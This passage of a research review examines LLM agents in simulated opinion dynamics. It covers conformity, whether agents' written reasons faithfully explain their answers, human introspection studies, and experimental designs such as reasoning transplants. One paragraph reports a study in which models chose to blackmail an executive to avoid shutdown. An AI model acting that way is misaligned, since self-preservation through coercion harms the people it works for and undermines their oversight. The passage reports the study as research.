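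No study has measured this. The calculation assumes that every agent starts on the other side, that every exposure is to a unanimous group, that *p* is the same for all agents and rounds, that exposures are independent and that nobody converts back. If converted agents had a 10% chance of returning to their first opinion each round, the shares would settle at *p* / (*p* + 0.1), or 57% and 40%, and the difference would last.

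Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Soffer and colleagues always took the most likely next token, so the same prompt would produce the same answer every time. Their 13.3% is a share of trials, not the chance that any one agent gives in at each exposure. If agents saw an identical prompt ten times, the share converted would still be 13.3%. Prompts in a simulation do change from round to round, so the true figure could lie anywhere between 13.3% and the figure that assumes independence, or outside that range.

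How often an agent gives up a correct answer may also depend on its earlier rounds with the same peers. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025), peers answered correctly in earlier rounds and then gave a wrong answer. Llama3-70B gave up a correct answer 33.9% of the time after one earlier round and 44.4% after five.

If agents see one another's reasons, as they do in many opinion-dynamics experiments, a reasoning field also changes what each agent reads, not just how it answers. Hussain and Nielbo found that wrong peers who added a one-line reason overturned 24.9% of correct exam answers, compared with 22.8% for a bare answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports a larger difference for GPT-4o, which changed its answer 22.6 percentage points more often after wrong arguments specific to the question than after bare stances. The researchers had picked cases in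 which arguments seemed likely to work, so the usual difference is probably smaller. Reasoning first could therefore make agents both harder to persuade and more persuasive, and we can't tell from the conformity rates alone which effect would be larger.

### Do groups of agents agree more than people do?

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) compared groups of agents with 100 real groups that had discussed the Wason card task, a logic puzzle. People see four cards, such as A, K, 4 and 7, and must say which ones to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, and most people get it wrong. Each agent started from the answer one real participant had given before the discussion. All the agents used the same DeepSeek model, in either chat or reasoning mode.

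Unanimity is hard to compare between people and agents because some people never spoke, so the best comparison uses the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke. In 51.1% of these groups, everyone gave the same answer at the end, compared with 85.2% of the matching agent groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

Reasoning increased agreement even though it reduces conformity. Shao also ran all 100 groups with the other agents' messages hidden, much like the solo runs in Fadel and colleagues' experiment, and the results of those runs largely explain the increase.

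| Groups in full agreement | Messages hidden | Messages visible |
|---|---|---|
| Chat mode | 31.0% | 87.0% |
| Reasoning mode | 91.0% | 100.0% |

In chat mode, most of the agreement depended on agents reading what the others wrote. In reasoning mode, the agents nearly always agreed without reading anything, and every such agreement was on the correct answer. They had apparently dropped their assigned answers and solved the puzzle. Even in the ordinary discussions, only 17.1% of reasoning agents kept their assigned answer throughout, compared with 34.6% in chat mode.

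Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern". Reasoning groups still agreed 98.7% of the time, but 74.0% of all groups now agreed on a wrong answer. Shao did not run this version with hidden messages, so the agents may have misled one another or each made the same mistake independently.

The risk with opinions is that the model's own preferred view acts as the solution does in a puzzle. If reasoning leads every agent away from its persona and towards that view, the group will converge without any social influence. In Shao's one test on a subjective question, however, agents replaying a classroom discussion about using AI to hire people converged less than the students had. The test had only 20 students in five groups, so it justifies little more than caution about the puzzle result.

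### A simulated citizens' panel

A larger study of opinions also found that agents' views changed with little influence from their peers. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, recreated a 2017 panel of South Korean citizens who debated whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, they built 498 agents from real respondents' survey records and had them debate in groups of six for three rounds. The agents wrote arguments for one another to read, but reasoning mode was off, so the study can't compare results with and without it.

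Among the real citizens who took a side, support for resuming construction was 59.3% before the final session and 59.2% after it. Support among the agents ended between 31% and 49%, depending on the model. When each agent wrote the same number of turns but saw only its own, final support for every model was within 9 percentage points of its level after a debate.

Jang and colleagues also gave agents an argument against their current position and varied only who had supposedly made it. In all six models, fewer agents changed sides when the argument came from another participant than when it had no named source. When the researchers attributed the argument to the agent's own previous turn, 81% to 93% of agents changed sides.

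An agent could easily give little weight to one peer and still conform to a unanimous group of seven. Here a single participant made the argument, while the conformity experiments used a unanimous group, so the two findings can both hold.

An agent's own earlier words strongly affect whether it changes its position, which matters for any experiment that keeps written reasons in memory. In debates on other policy questions, Jang and colleagues found that about half the agents changed sides when the prompt did not restate their starting position, and far fewer did when one line restated it. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, found an even larger effect on factual questions. Qwen3.5-4B gave in to three wrong peers 8% of the time when it could see its own earlier answer and 89% of the time when the experimenters hid that answer.

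A reasoning field can affect how an agent responds to others both when the agent writes its reasons and when it rereads them in the next round. If agents change their opinions less in a simulation with reasons than in one without, they may have weighed their neighbours' arguments more carefully, or they may just have been rereading a longer record of their own position.

### Do agents' reasons mention the peers who moved them?

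The most direct measurement comes from Weng and colleagues, who asked two models that had gone along with their peers why they had chosen their answers, what they thought of the others' answers and what they would choose if asked again. Llama3-70B reported being influenced by its peers in 160 of 254 cases (63%), and Qwen2-72B did so in 7 of 260 (3%). In some cases where Qwen2-72B had switched to the right answer, it attributed the change to its own reflection.

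Even the higher figure is hard to interpret. The questions drew attention to the other answers, which an ordinary reasoning field does not do. In 129 of its 160 admissions, Llama also said that it would now change its answer, so it may have been backing down under questioning. The researchers interviewed only models that had conformed, so we do not know how often Llama would admit to being influenced when it had not been. A fair test would have models write their reasons before their opinions and count how often they credit the peers who changed their minds, but no one seems to have done this.

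The cue tests on exam questions offer only indirect evidence about neighbouring agents, because the cues were a professor's view and the model's own supposed earlier answer. Models could acknowledge a neighbour's view more or less often than either of those.

Mentioning peers is not good evidence of being influenced by them either. Jang and colleagues had two language models rate how much each turn in a debate responded to the other agents, from 0 to 1. Groups in which no agent changed sides scored 0.96, and groups in which some did scored 0.85. An agent that writes "I understand my neighbours' concerns about parking" may be explaining why it has not changed sides.

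*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the point at which peers influence an agent's answer. The researchers had three copies of a model discuss 2,400 questions, a third of them about values and moral judgement. When an agent changed its answer, they checked what it would have said if forced to answer immediately, before writing any reasons. The table shows how often this forced answer matched the agent's eventual answer. For comparison, agents also reconsidered the same questions without seeing their peers.

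| Model | After reading peers | Without peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

So about half to two-thirds of the changes after a discussion were predictable as soon as the agent had read its peers' messages. As with other early predictions, a match does not prove that the reasons had no effect. But suppose the simulated homeowner reads her neighbours' messages, switches to "oppose" and then writes a paragraph weighing rents against traffic. In many such cases she would have answered "oppose" without the paragraph, and the messages would explain the switch better than the paragraph does.

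An agent that repeats its peers' answer may still retain some of the information behind its own. Ni and Zou asked models for facts that take two steps to find, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. After three peers all said Rome, some agents said Rome too. In three of the four models, the activations of agents that gave in still contained clear traces of the original middle step, which here would be Spain, although nobody had mentioned it. Ni and Zou do not claim that the agents privately believed the original answer, but the finding suggests that counting matching answers can overstate how far a group has come to agree. The same could be true of opinions, though nobody has studied this yet.

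## Do simulated people give the reasons that real people have?

In the most direct comparison so far, simulated people mostly did not give the reasons that real people have. Even perfectly faithful reasons would explain only the model's answers, so this question needs separate evidence. Suppose a simulated homeowner opposes the flats "because of the traffic", and tests confirm that traffic affected the model's answer. That explains why real homeowners oppose the flats only if traffic tends to affect their opinions too, and they may instead be worried about the value of their houses. Even if simulated and real answers match, the reasons may not, since people can hold the same opinion for different reasons.

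### Different reasons for the same behaviour

Kim and Boggust (2026), in *What People Almost Did*, argue that getting people's reasons right matters most when researchers use a simulation to choose a remedy. One teenager drafts a post about a bad day, worries about who will see it and deletes it. Another never thinks of posting. Their recorded behaviour is the same, but only the first might post more if fewer people could see it. Similarly, a pregnant woman may miss an automated health call because she shares a phone or because she distrusts the caller, and a more trusted voice would help only in the second case.

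Kim and Boggust therefore propose checking the scenario, the reasoning and the action together. They say a simulation has representational adequacy if its reasoning matches what members of the population would say in that situation, at least in the respects the researcher's claim depends on. A simulation could be adequate for studying whether fear of an audience keeps teenagers quiet but inadequate for studying addiction to a platform. It could also get the share of silent teenagers right but attribute the fear to the wrong teenagers.

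Kim and Boggust distinguish adequacy from faithfulness. If a model's stated reasons match people's but are unfaithful, the match shows only that the model's rationalisation resembles people's reasons. Kim and Boggust measured nothing themselves, and they say that how to measure adequacy is an open problem.

### Putting simulated reasons in place of real ones

Pandey and Jajoo (2026) studied part of this question in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*. They showed 94 Indian women aged 22 to 40 three ideas for sunscreen products: an Ayurvedic one for 499 rupees, a dermatologist's for 699 and a Korean one for 1,299. The women rated how likely they were to buy each one, from 1 to 5, and then wrote why, which gave 282 ratings with reasons.

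Language models then coded each text on seven kinds of reason, without seeing the rating:

- value for money
- trust in the product's claims
- natural or traditional ingredients
- premium or Korean appeal
- fit with Indian skin and climate
- feel and daily use
- safety

Each kind of reason got +1 if it was a reason to buy, -1 if it was a reason not to buy and 0 if the woman did not give it. A woman who called the product too expensive for daily use would get -1 for value.

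Pandey and Jajoo then fitted a statistical model that predicted each rating from the woman's background, her sunscreen habits, the product and the seven codes. They tested it on women left out of the fitting. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.625 points, compared with 0.863 for a version without the codes.

They then kept the fitted model and replaced the women's reasons with simulated ones. In one simulation, a language model wrote a survey response from a persona and general information about similar respondents. In another, the language model read what the real woman had written about the other two products, then answered as a sceptic, an enthusiast and someone in between.

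| Reasons given to the statistical model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 0.625 |
| None (all codes set to 0) | 0.918 |
| Real reasons, shuffled between ratings | 1.001 |
| Simulated, three voices | 1.013 |
| Simulated, one response | 1.140 |

Predictions were less accurate with the simulated reasons than with no reasons, and no more accurate than with reasons shuffled at random. The simulated reasons may still have contained some information. The statistical model had been fitted to real reasons, so it gave the codes a lot of weight, and wrong codes pulled its predictions far off. If it had been fitted to simulated reasons, it could have given them less weight.

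Comparing the codes directly avoids this problem. Pandey and Jajoo counted the reasons that the woman and the simulation both gave, then divided by the number of different reasons that at least one of them gave. If she mentions value and safety, and the simulation mentions value, ingredients and climate, they share one reason out of four, an overlap of 0.25. The average overlap was 0.20 for the single response and 0.22 for the three voices.

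The simulations often repeated the product's selling points. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, but a simulation might list the same ingredients as a reason to buy. The single-response simulation recovered 56% of the women's reasons for buying but only 23% of their reasons against it. If the same happened with affordable flats, simulated residents would tend to repeat the developer's case and leave out residents' objections.

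Comparing ratings alone would have hidden much of this. When Pandey and Jajoo took a rating directly from the three-voice texts, the average error was 0.867, about the same as the error of the statistical model fitted without reasons.

The study is weaker evidence about why the women gave the ratings they did. They wrote their reasons after giving the rating, as in the label-first format, so someone who had just given a 2 would naturally write something negative. A simple count of positive and negative remarks predicted the ratings with an error of 0.593, slightly better than the seven codes did, so the codes may have helped mainly by showing whether a woman liked the product, rather than why. No simulation could have recovered all the reasons, since even models trained on the women's codes had only modest success in predicting them from background, habits and product.

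### Is plausible language enough?

Li, Wu and colleagues argue in *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) that the usual methods of building simulated people, including personas and chain-of-thought prompts, assume that plausible language implies plausible reasoning. Researchers check whether a simulated person takes a believable position and explains it fluently, but they rarely check whether it would change that position for the right reasons if the facts changed.

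The paper proposes interviewing people instead and turning each interview into a diagram of causes and effects. In its example, a person says that openness about how surveillance data is used would ease privacy concerns. If a researcher sets openness to "high" in that person's diagram, the probability of being concerned about privacy falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the probability of opposing surveillance from 0.7 to 0.2. An agent built this way has a written rule connecting its reasons to its opinion, much as agents do in the classical models of opinion dynamics. The paper illustrates the method but does not test whether such agents predict real changes of mind.

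Li and colleagues also consider the objection that people rationalise after the fact too, so a model that does the same may be more realistic. They reply that human justifications, however imperfect, still draw on memory, values and beliefs about causes, while a model's justifications have no such basis. Their claim about models is too strong, because Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations carry some information about their own decisions. The claim about people depends on how well people know their own reasons, as does the proposal to build agents from interviews.

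### How well do people know their own reasons?

Psychologists have argued about how accurately people report their reasons since *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people often misreport what influenced them. In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

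Another of their studies closely resembles the cue tests on language models. Students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which were expected to make them answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. On average, memorising a related pair raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10% to 20%. The students hardly ever gave the word pairs as a reason, and instead wrote things like "My mother uses Tide".

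Nisbett and Wilson estimated how many students each word pair had influenced by taking the number who gave the word and subtracting the number who would have given it anyway. Across the eight words, the number of students who reported an influence when asked directly ranged from 0% to 244% of this estimate, so for some words far more students reported an influence than the estimate suggests were influenced.

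Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements with general theories about what usually causes such judgements. If so, an outsider with the same theories should explain them equally well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job application in which five details varied, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee. The women judged the applicant and reported how each detail had affected their judgements. Observers who had not read an application guessed how such details would affect a person's judgement. The table gives the correlations.

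| Judgement of the applicant | Women's reports and the true effects | Women's reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Likeability | -.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy for clients | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

Each correlation is based on only five details, so the figures are rough. But the women's reports were close to the observers' guesses whether or not the reports were accurate. Nisbett and Wilson therefore argued that even an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an informed observer's guess.

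This also suggests how a simulation could match the reasons people state without matching what caused their choices. Language models learn from text in which people explain themselves, so they have probably picked up the same general theories. A model asked why someone chose a pair of stockings would probably mention the knit, as the shoppers might, and both explanations could be wrong.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that another influence may have mattered more than the one under study. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study confuses the causes of a decision process with the process itself. On this view, a shopper could correctly report comparing the knit of each pair without knowing that their position had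 influenced the comparison. This argument defends introspection, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what changed the choice.

The strongest reply is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes such as size and traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 in a study of films. Decision scientists had predicted .44 for the homes.

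Participants also passed Nisbett and Wilson's test by describing the weights behind their own choices more accurately than observers did. The observers saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for accuracy, but their correlations were lower by .17 for homes and .25 for films. So people seem to know something about their own choices that an observer cannot work out.

The conditions favoured accurate reports, because the attributes were listed on the screen and participants knew from the start to notice how they were choosing. The results are compatible with the stocking study if people can report how they weighed the features they considered but overlook influences they would not think of as reasons. For example, a homeowner may know that traffic mattered more to her than rents without knowing that the order of the survey questions also affected her answer.

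### Reasons for answers people did not give

Experiments on choice blindness ask people to explain a choice they never made. In the first experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes handed them the other photograph by sleight of hand. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of the swaps went undetected at the time, and some participants justified their choice with features that only the swapped face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the reasons for swapped and real choices did not differ significantly in certainty, detail or emotion.

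*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) did the same with opinions. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements, then used a hidden paper slip to reverse the meaning of two of them. When the participants read out and explained their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed opinion as their own, and many argued coherently for it. People with stronger opinions noticed more often, but 31% of reversals went uncorrected even when the original answer was at the very end of the scale. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a study during a Swedish election in which participants detected no more than 22% of altered political answers.

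People who accept a swapped answer may not have lost track of their original one. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) altered answers in an online survey before an Argentine election. Participants accepted 55% of the changes, but they were less confident in those answers than in unaltered ones. Telling them that their views were closer to the other candidate's did not significantly change how they planned to vote.

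Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found that many people notice a swap and keep quiet. When choosing between colour photographs, 41 participants objected to 56% of the swaps. Once they knew about the swaps, they could identify 83% of those they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened at swapped pictures they did not object to, a sign of surprise. Of the ten who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had simply given reasons for them. With faces, however, participants could later identify only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, so real blindness may be more common with some materials than others.

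People can give convincing reasons for an answer that those reasons did not cause, whether they fail to notice the swap or just go along with it. Blumenau found that writing reasons first barely changed political opinions, which is consistent with this but has other explanations.

### Using an imperfect standard

The reasons people give for their opinions are an imperfect standard for judging simulated reasons. A simulation that reproduced them exactly would show how people explain their opinions, which is useful for studying public debate, but it might not show why they hold those opinions.

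However, people's mistakes about their own reasons do not make a model's reasons better evidence. A model's rationalisations would be realistic only if they went wrong where people's do. The explanations from Matton and colleagues' GPT models left out the effect of mentioning wealth, which seems to have come from safety training, and there is no reason to expect the same omission in people. A model playing a real homeowner is also like the observers in Morris and colleagues' study, but it usually has less information, because it is given her profile instead of a hundred of her choices. The homeowner can be wrong about her reasons, but she has information about them that the model lacks.

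Simulated reasons are easier to defend as a source of hypotheses. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, argue that simulations help social science mainly by revealing patterns and suggesting explanations to test. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation did this without copying any real city. It showed that simple rules about neighbours are enough to divide a population. A suggestion doesn't have to be faithful, or even true, to be worth testing. If simulated homeowners keep mentioning construction noise, a researcher can add one question about it to a survey of real homeowners, and little is lost if the guess is wrong.

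Schelling wrote the rules of his simulated city, so he knew why it divided. A language model's rules are hidden, and Wu and colleagues warn against treating a model's account of its own decisions as evidence that a simulation reflects real social dynamics.

Simulated reasons may be too uniform even as a source of hypotheses. Wu and colleagues argue that language models tend to behave like an average person. Of the 21 simulation studies they reviewed, fewer than half checked how much the agents' behaviour varied, and most of those found less variety than among people. In the sunscreen study, the three-voice simulation produced 63% of the reasons that the women gave, but only 23% of the reasons it produced were ones the woman in question had used. Missing reasons are a bigger problem than false ones, which a researcher can discard by asking real people. A survey built only from simulated reasons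 would omit the missing ones, which is particularly serious if they are objections.

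## How can an experiment test whether its reasoning field is evidence?

An experiment can test its reasoning field by separately changing what the agent reads and what it writes, and checking how each change affects the label. How much testing is needed depends on the claim. The table ranks four claims a researcher might base on an agent's text, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What would support it |
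|---|---|
| The agent wrote this | The raw output, with its fields in their original order |
| This text affected the label | Repeated runs in which only the text changes |
| This peer's message caused the change | Runs in which chance decides who gets the message |
| People change their minds this way | An experiment in which chance decides which real people get the message |

Even the weakest claim about a reasoning field, that the model being tested wrote it, can be false. If a provider returns only a summary of the chain of thought, a different model may have written that summary.

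Evidence for one claim also doesn't count towards the next. If simulated homeowners are randomly assigned to receive a neighbour's message, and those who receive it oppose the flats more often, then the message caused the difference, whatever the homeowners wrote. Quoting a homeowner who credits her neighbour can't establish that the message had this effect. Nearly all the evidence for the claim about people comes from the human experiment, and the simulation mostly contributes the idea for that experiment.

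### Building the experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a neighbour's argument against the flats changes simulated homeowners' minds, and what part their written reasons play. One design covers all the claims about agents:

1. For each run, let chance decide whether the prompt contains the neighbour's argument or an unrelated message of similar length from the same neighbour, for example about bin collections.
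2. Ask for the belief report in all three formats (direct, label-first and reasoning-first) and keep the rest of the prompt the same.
3. Repeat every combination many times, including the direct one, to measure how much answers vary by chance.
4. Run the same agents for the same number of rounds without peers.
5. Show a separate model only the written reasons and have it guess the label.

With invented numbers, the share of homeowners who oppose the flats might look like this:

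| Format | Unrelated message | Neighbour's argument | Effect of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | .24 | .64 | .40 |
| Label-first | .25 | .64 | .39 |
| Reasoning-first | .30 | .62 | .32 |

The argument raises opposition in every format. Reasoning first raises opposition a little when the neighbour writes about bins, and reduces the argument's effect from .40 to .32. The label-first results are close to the direct ones, so the request to explain probably doesn't cause these changes.

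The wording of the direct prompt can change how much reasoning appears to help. Ariel and colleagues tried four ways of asking for the answer alone and compared pairs of models on grade-school maths. In 13% of pairs, changing the wording reversed which model gained more from reasoning. This fell to 1% when the researchers began the answer for the model and cut it short. But starting the reply can also change how some models answer, so neither method perfectly isolates the effect of reasoning.

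An experiment also needs to vary the order of the answer options, since reasoning can strengthen a model's preference for options in a particular position. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) randomises the order of "Yes" and "No" for every decision. Its prompts replace the peers' arguments with a single figure, the share of ten peers who gave the same answer as the agent. Researchers can set that figure exactly, but it leaves the agent with no arguments to respond to.

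A running simulation can randomly select which messages an agent sees. The program in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* picks a limited number of earlier posts at random from those an agent's neighbours have written. This is meant to give each neighbour equal weight in a fitted model. It would also let a researcher compare agents that happened to see different posts, although it doesn't randomise who the neighbours are.

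### Why the run without peers matters

Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. After each round, the agents answered six fixed survey items, which gave every agent a score from -1 to 1. The spread of opinions (the standard deviation of the scores) started at .47. The table compares how much the spread changed during the discussion with how much the final spread differed from that of a run without discussion.

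| Model | Change during discussion | Difference from the run without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | -.13 | -.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | -.35 | -.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | -.11 | +.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | -.31 | +.02 |

Agents from all four models converged during discussion. But Claude Opus 5 agents converged just as much without hearing from anyone, and Claude Sonnet 5 agents ended further apart with discussion than without it. GPT-4.1 agents drifted apart when alone, so discussion brought them together more than the first column suggests.

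The drift also depended on the personas. When the researchers gave the agents firmly committed personas, no agent from any of the five models tested changed sides without peers, but 40% of the Claude Opus 5 agents did with discussion.

The agents without peers also wrote no statements, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of reading messages from the effect of writing them. Fadel and colleagues' solo agents kept writing, which is better for studying written reasons.

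Agents that talk to one another are not independent observations. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026), 30 rounds of interaction shifted the answers that copies of an agent gave to an unrelated personality questionnaire, by about one standard deviation in both scenarios tested. The analysis therefore has to treat each run, rather than each agent, as one observation. If *N* agents work in groups of *m*, and the correlation between two agents in the same group is ρ, they carry about as much information as

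N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent agents. Twenty runs of 25 agents give 500 answers, but if ρ is .5 they are worth only about 38.

### What can a scorer learn from the text alone?

Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by showing only the text to a separate model, so that the model that wrote the reasons doesn't also judge them. This scorer's uncertainty (entropy) is 0.47 bits if it gives "oppose" a probability of 90%, and 1 bit if it gives 50%.

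The researcher should first remove any sentence that states the label, such as "so I oppose the flats", because it would give the scorer the answer. The scorer may guess the labels just as well when the model gives its label before its reasons, so accurate guesses show only that the reasons fit the label. Wrong guesses are more informative, because they suggest that something missing from the text helped determine the answer.

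### The transplant test

The three formats can't measure how much of the neighbour's influence passes through the written reasons. The direct format measures the argument's effect when the agent writes no reasons, and this may differ from the effect that bypasses the reasons when the agent does write them. The transplant test separates the influence that passes through the reasons from the influence that bypasses them. In this test, an agent that has seen the argument continues from reasoning written without it.

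Let x₁ be the prompt with the neighbour's argument and x₀ the prompt with the message about bins. Let c₁ be reasoning written after x₁ and c₀ reasoning written after x₀. P(x, c) is the probability of "oppose" when the prompt is *x* and the reasoning is *c*, averaged over many texts:

P(x_i, c_j) = Σ_c p(c | x_j) · p(oppose | x_i, c)

The ordinary reasoning-first runs already give P(x₀, c₀) = .30 and P(x₁, c₁) = .62. The remaining step is the transplant:

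1. Save the reasoning from many runs with the message about bins.
2. Put each text into the reasoning field of a prompt that contains the neighbour's argument.
3. Let the model write only the label.

Suppose 52% of these labels are "oppose", so P(x₁, c₀) = .52. Then

direct effect = P(x₁, c₀) − P(x₀, c₀) = .52 − .30 = .22

effect through the text = P(x₁, c₁) − P(x₁, c₀) = .62 − .52 = .10

Of the total change of .32, .22 remains when the homeowner's reasons are ones she wrote without seeing the neighbour's argument. More than two-thirds of the neighbour's influence therefore does not pass through the text of her reasons.

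A language model with no hidden reasoning computes its label from the prompt and the text so far, so replacing the reasoning text replaces everything the reasoning step could pass on. We couldn't run this test on people, because we can't give someone the thoughts she would have had if her neighbour had kept quiet.

The .10 shows that the argument changed what the homeowner wrote, and that this changed some labels. Finding out whether she mentioned the neighbour requires a cue test.

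The test needs about 380 independent labels in each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing .52 from .62. Where the provider allows it, reading the model's probability of "oppose" directly removes the noise from sampling labels but not the variation between texts.

### What have transplants found so far?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applied this approach to exam-style questions that contained a cue, using reasoning that did not mention the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, part of its effect passed through the reasoning in all nine combinations of three small models and three sets of questions. The direct effect was larger than the effect through the reasoning for Gemma 3 4B on two of the sets, and smaller for Llama 3 8B on two. When the cue was metadata that named the answer, the direct effect was generally larger.

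For Qwen3-32B, the reasoning reduced the effect of the metadata cue. A percentage is misleading in such a case. If the direct effect were .40 and the effect through the text were -.08, the total would again be .32, and the direct effect would be 125% of it. Reporting both effects in points is safer.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, made the opposite transplant, moving reasoning that a model had written after seeing a professor's wrong answer into a prompt that didn't mention the professor. For 40 exam questions, they added the reasoning one sentence at a time and sampled 100 continuations from each point. The wrong answer usually became more likely gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Models that had seen the cue also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests less self-correction. If opinions work the same way, a researcher may find no single sentence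 in a homeowner's paragraph that carried her neighbour's influence.

### When the two routes interact

The effect of the text may depend on whether the agent has also seen the argument. A paragraph about traffic might have a larger effect if a neighbour has just complained about traffic. Measuring this requires the opposite transplant, P(x₀, c₁). If this is .34, changing the text adds .04 when the prompt is about bins (.34 − .30), compared with .10 when it contains the argument. The difference of .06 is the interaction.

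*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* measures the effect of the text at the prompt without the cue, which would be .04 here. Adding the direct effect of .22 gives .26, which is .06 less than the total effect, and that difference is the interaction. The direct effect also depends on the definition. It is .22 with the bin-message reasoning and .28 with the other reasoning (.62 − .34). Both definitions are valid, so a paper should report all four probabilities.

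### Reasoning that doesn't belong in the prompt

Transplanted reasoning can fit poorly with its new prompt. If "I haven't heard any objections" appears just below a neighbour's objection, the model may correct or ignore it. The label then depends more on the prompt, which makes the prompt's direct effect look larger than it is.

Macar and colleagues found a related problem when they inserted single sentences into the reasoning of models that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Sentences written by hand, or taken from another model or a different run of the same model, had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

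The researcher can avoid the most obvious contradictions by using an unrelated message from the same neighbour instead of no message. They can also sample many texts from the prompt with the argument and keep those that resemble the bin-message reasoning, though such texts may be rare. As a further check, they can move reasoning from one run of the bin prompt to another. If the result is no longer .30, the insertion itself is changing the answers.

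Researchers with access to a model's internals have other options. Jia and colleagues block the answer's access to the prompt and measure how much the answer changes. For a persona, this removes the whole profile along with the neighbour's message, so it tests a broader question. When they checked one of their measures of whether the text was necessary against how often the models acknowledged a cue, it also ranked two models in the wrong order. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaces the activations at the reasoning tokens and compares the damage with that from similar replacements elsewhere. Plausible reasoning sometimes had almost no influence on the answer. The results varied so much between models and tasks that researchers can't assume one model's result holds for another.

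### Reasoning that the provider hides

The transplant test requires the researcher to write the start of the model's reply, which some providers don't allow. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Fable 5 rejects requests that do this and never returns its raw chain of thought. Anthropic also rejects these requests for Claude Fable 5.1. A researcher could paste the reasoning into the question instead, but the model would then read it as someone else's text and could reason privately before answering.

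When a closed model hides its reasoning, an experiment with random messages can still show that a neighbour changed the label. It can't show how much of that influence passed through the visible reasons, because the model may have settled on an answer in its hidden reasoning first. Researchers could run the same experiment on an open model, but the share of influence that passes through the visible reasons may differ in the closed one.

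### Keeping the belief outside the language model

Researchers can also avoid relying on the agent's account by keeping its belief in a separate program. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, each agent's belief *b* is a probability between 0 and 1. A language model turns the number into a spoken comment. A second call to the model reads the comment and returns a number *e*, which says how strongly it supports one side. The listener's belief then changes by a fixed rule:

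b′ = b + η(e − b) + ρ(b₀ − b)

The first correction moves the belief towards the comment, and the second pulls it back towards the agent's initial belief b₀. A stubbornness setting κ determines both weights, as if the agent had heard κ comments before the discussion began. Suppose an agent starts at .50 and hears a comment with *e* = .9. Its belief rises to .50 + .4/5 = .58 if κ is 4, but only to .50 + .4/17 ≈ .52 if κ is 16.

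The researchers ran groups of 20 agents on four models, on the topic of whether an invented town should choose railways or roads. When some agents were stubborn, the Friedkin–Johnsen model closely predicted the final beliefs (R² = .93 to .99). The researchers could also recover the order of the κ settings from how listeners responded to speakers' beliefs.

The program records every change of belief and the comment that produced it, so nobody has to ask the agent why it changed its mind. The record also exposed errors in how the models turned beliefs into words and back. Groups of easily persuaded agents should have settled at .50. They did with GPT-5.4, but settled at .15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at .01 with Llama 4 Scout. Small misreadings in one direction had added up to a shift that would have looked like persuasion in an ordinary simulation.

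This certainty comes from choosing the rule in advance, so the simulation can't show how people revise their beliefs. The rule also can't produce a tipping point, where a small committed group suddenly wins over the majority. Each comment needs two model calls, and the researchers had to score 100 example comments by hand to calibrate the readings. They tested only one fictional topic and didn't compare the results with how real people change their minds.

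### Recovering hidden leanings from behaviour

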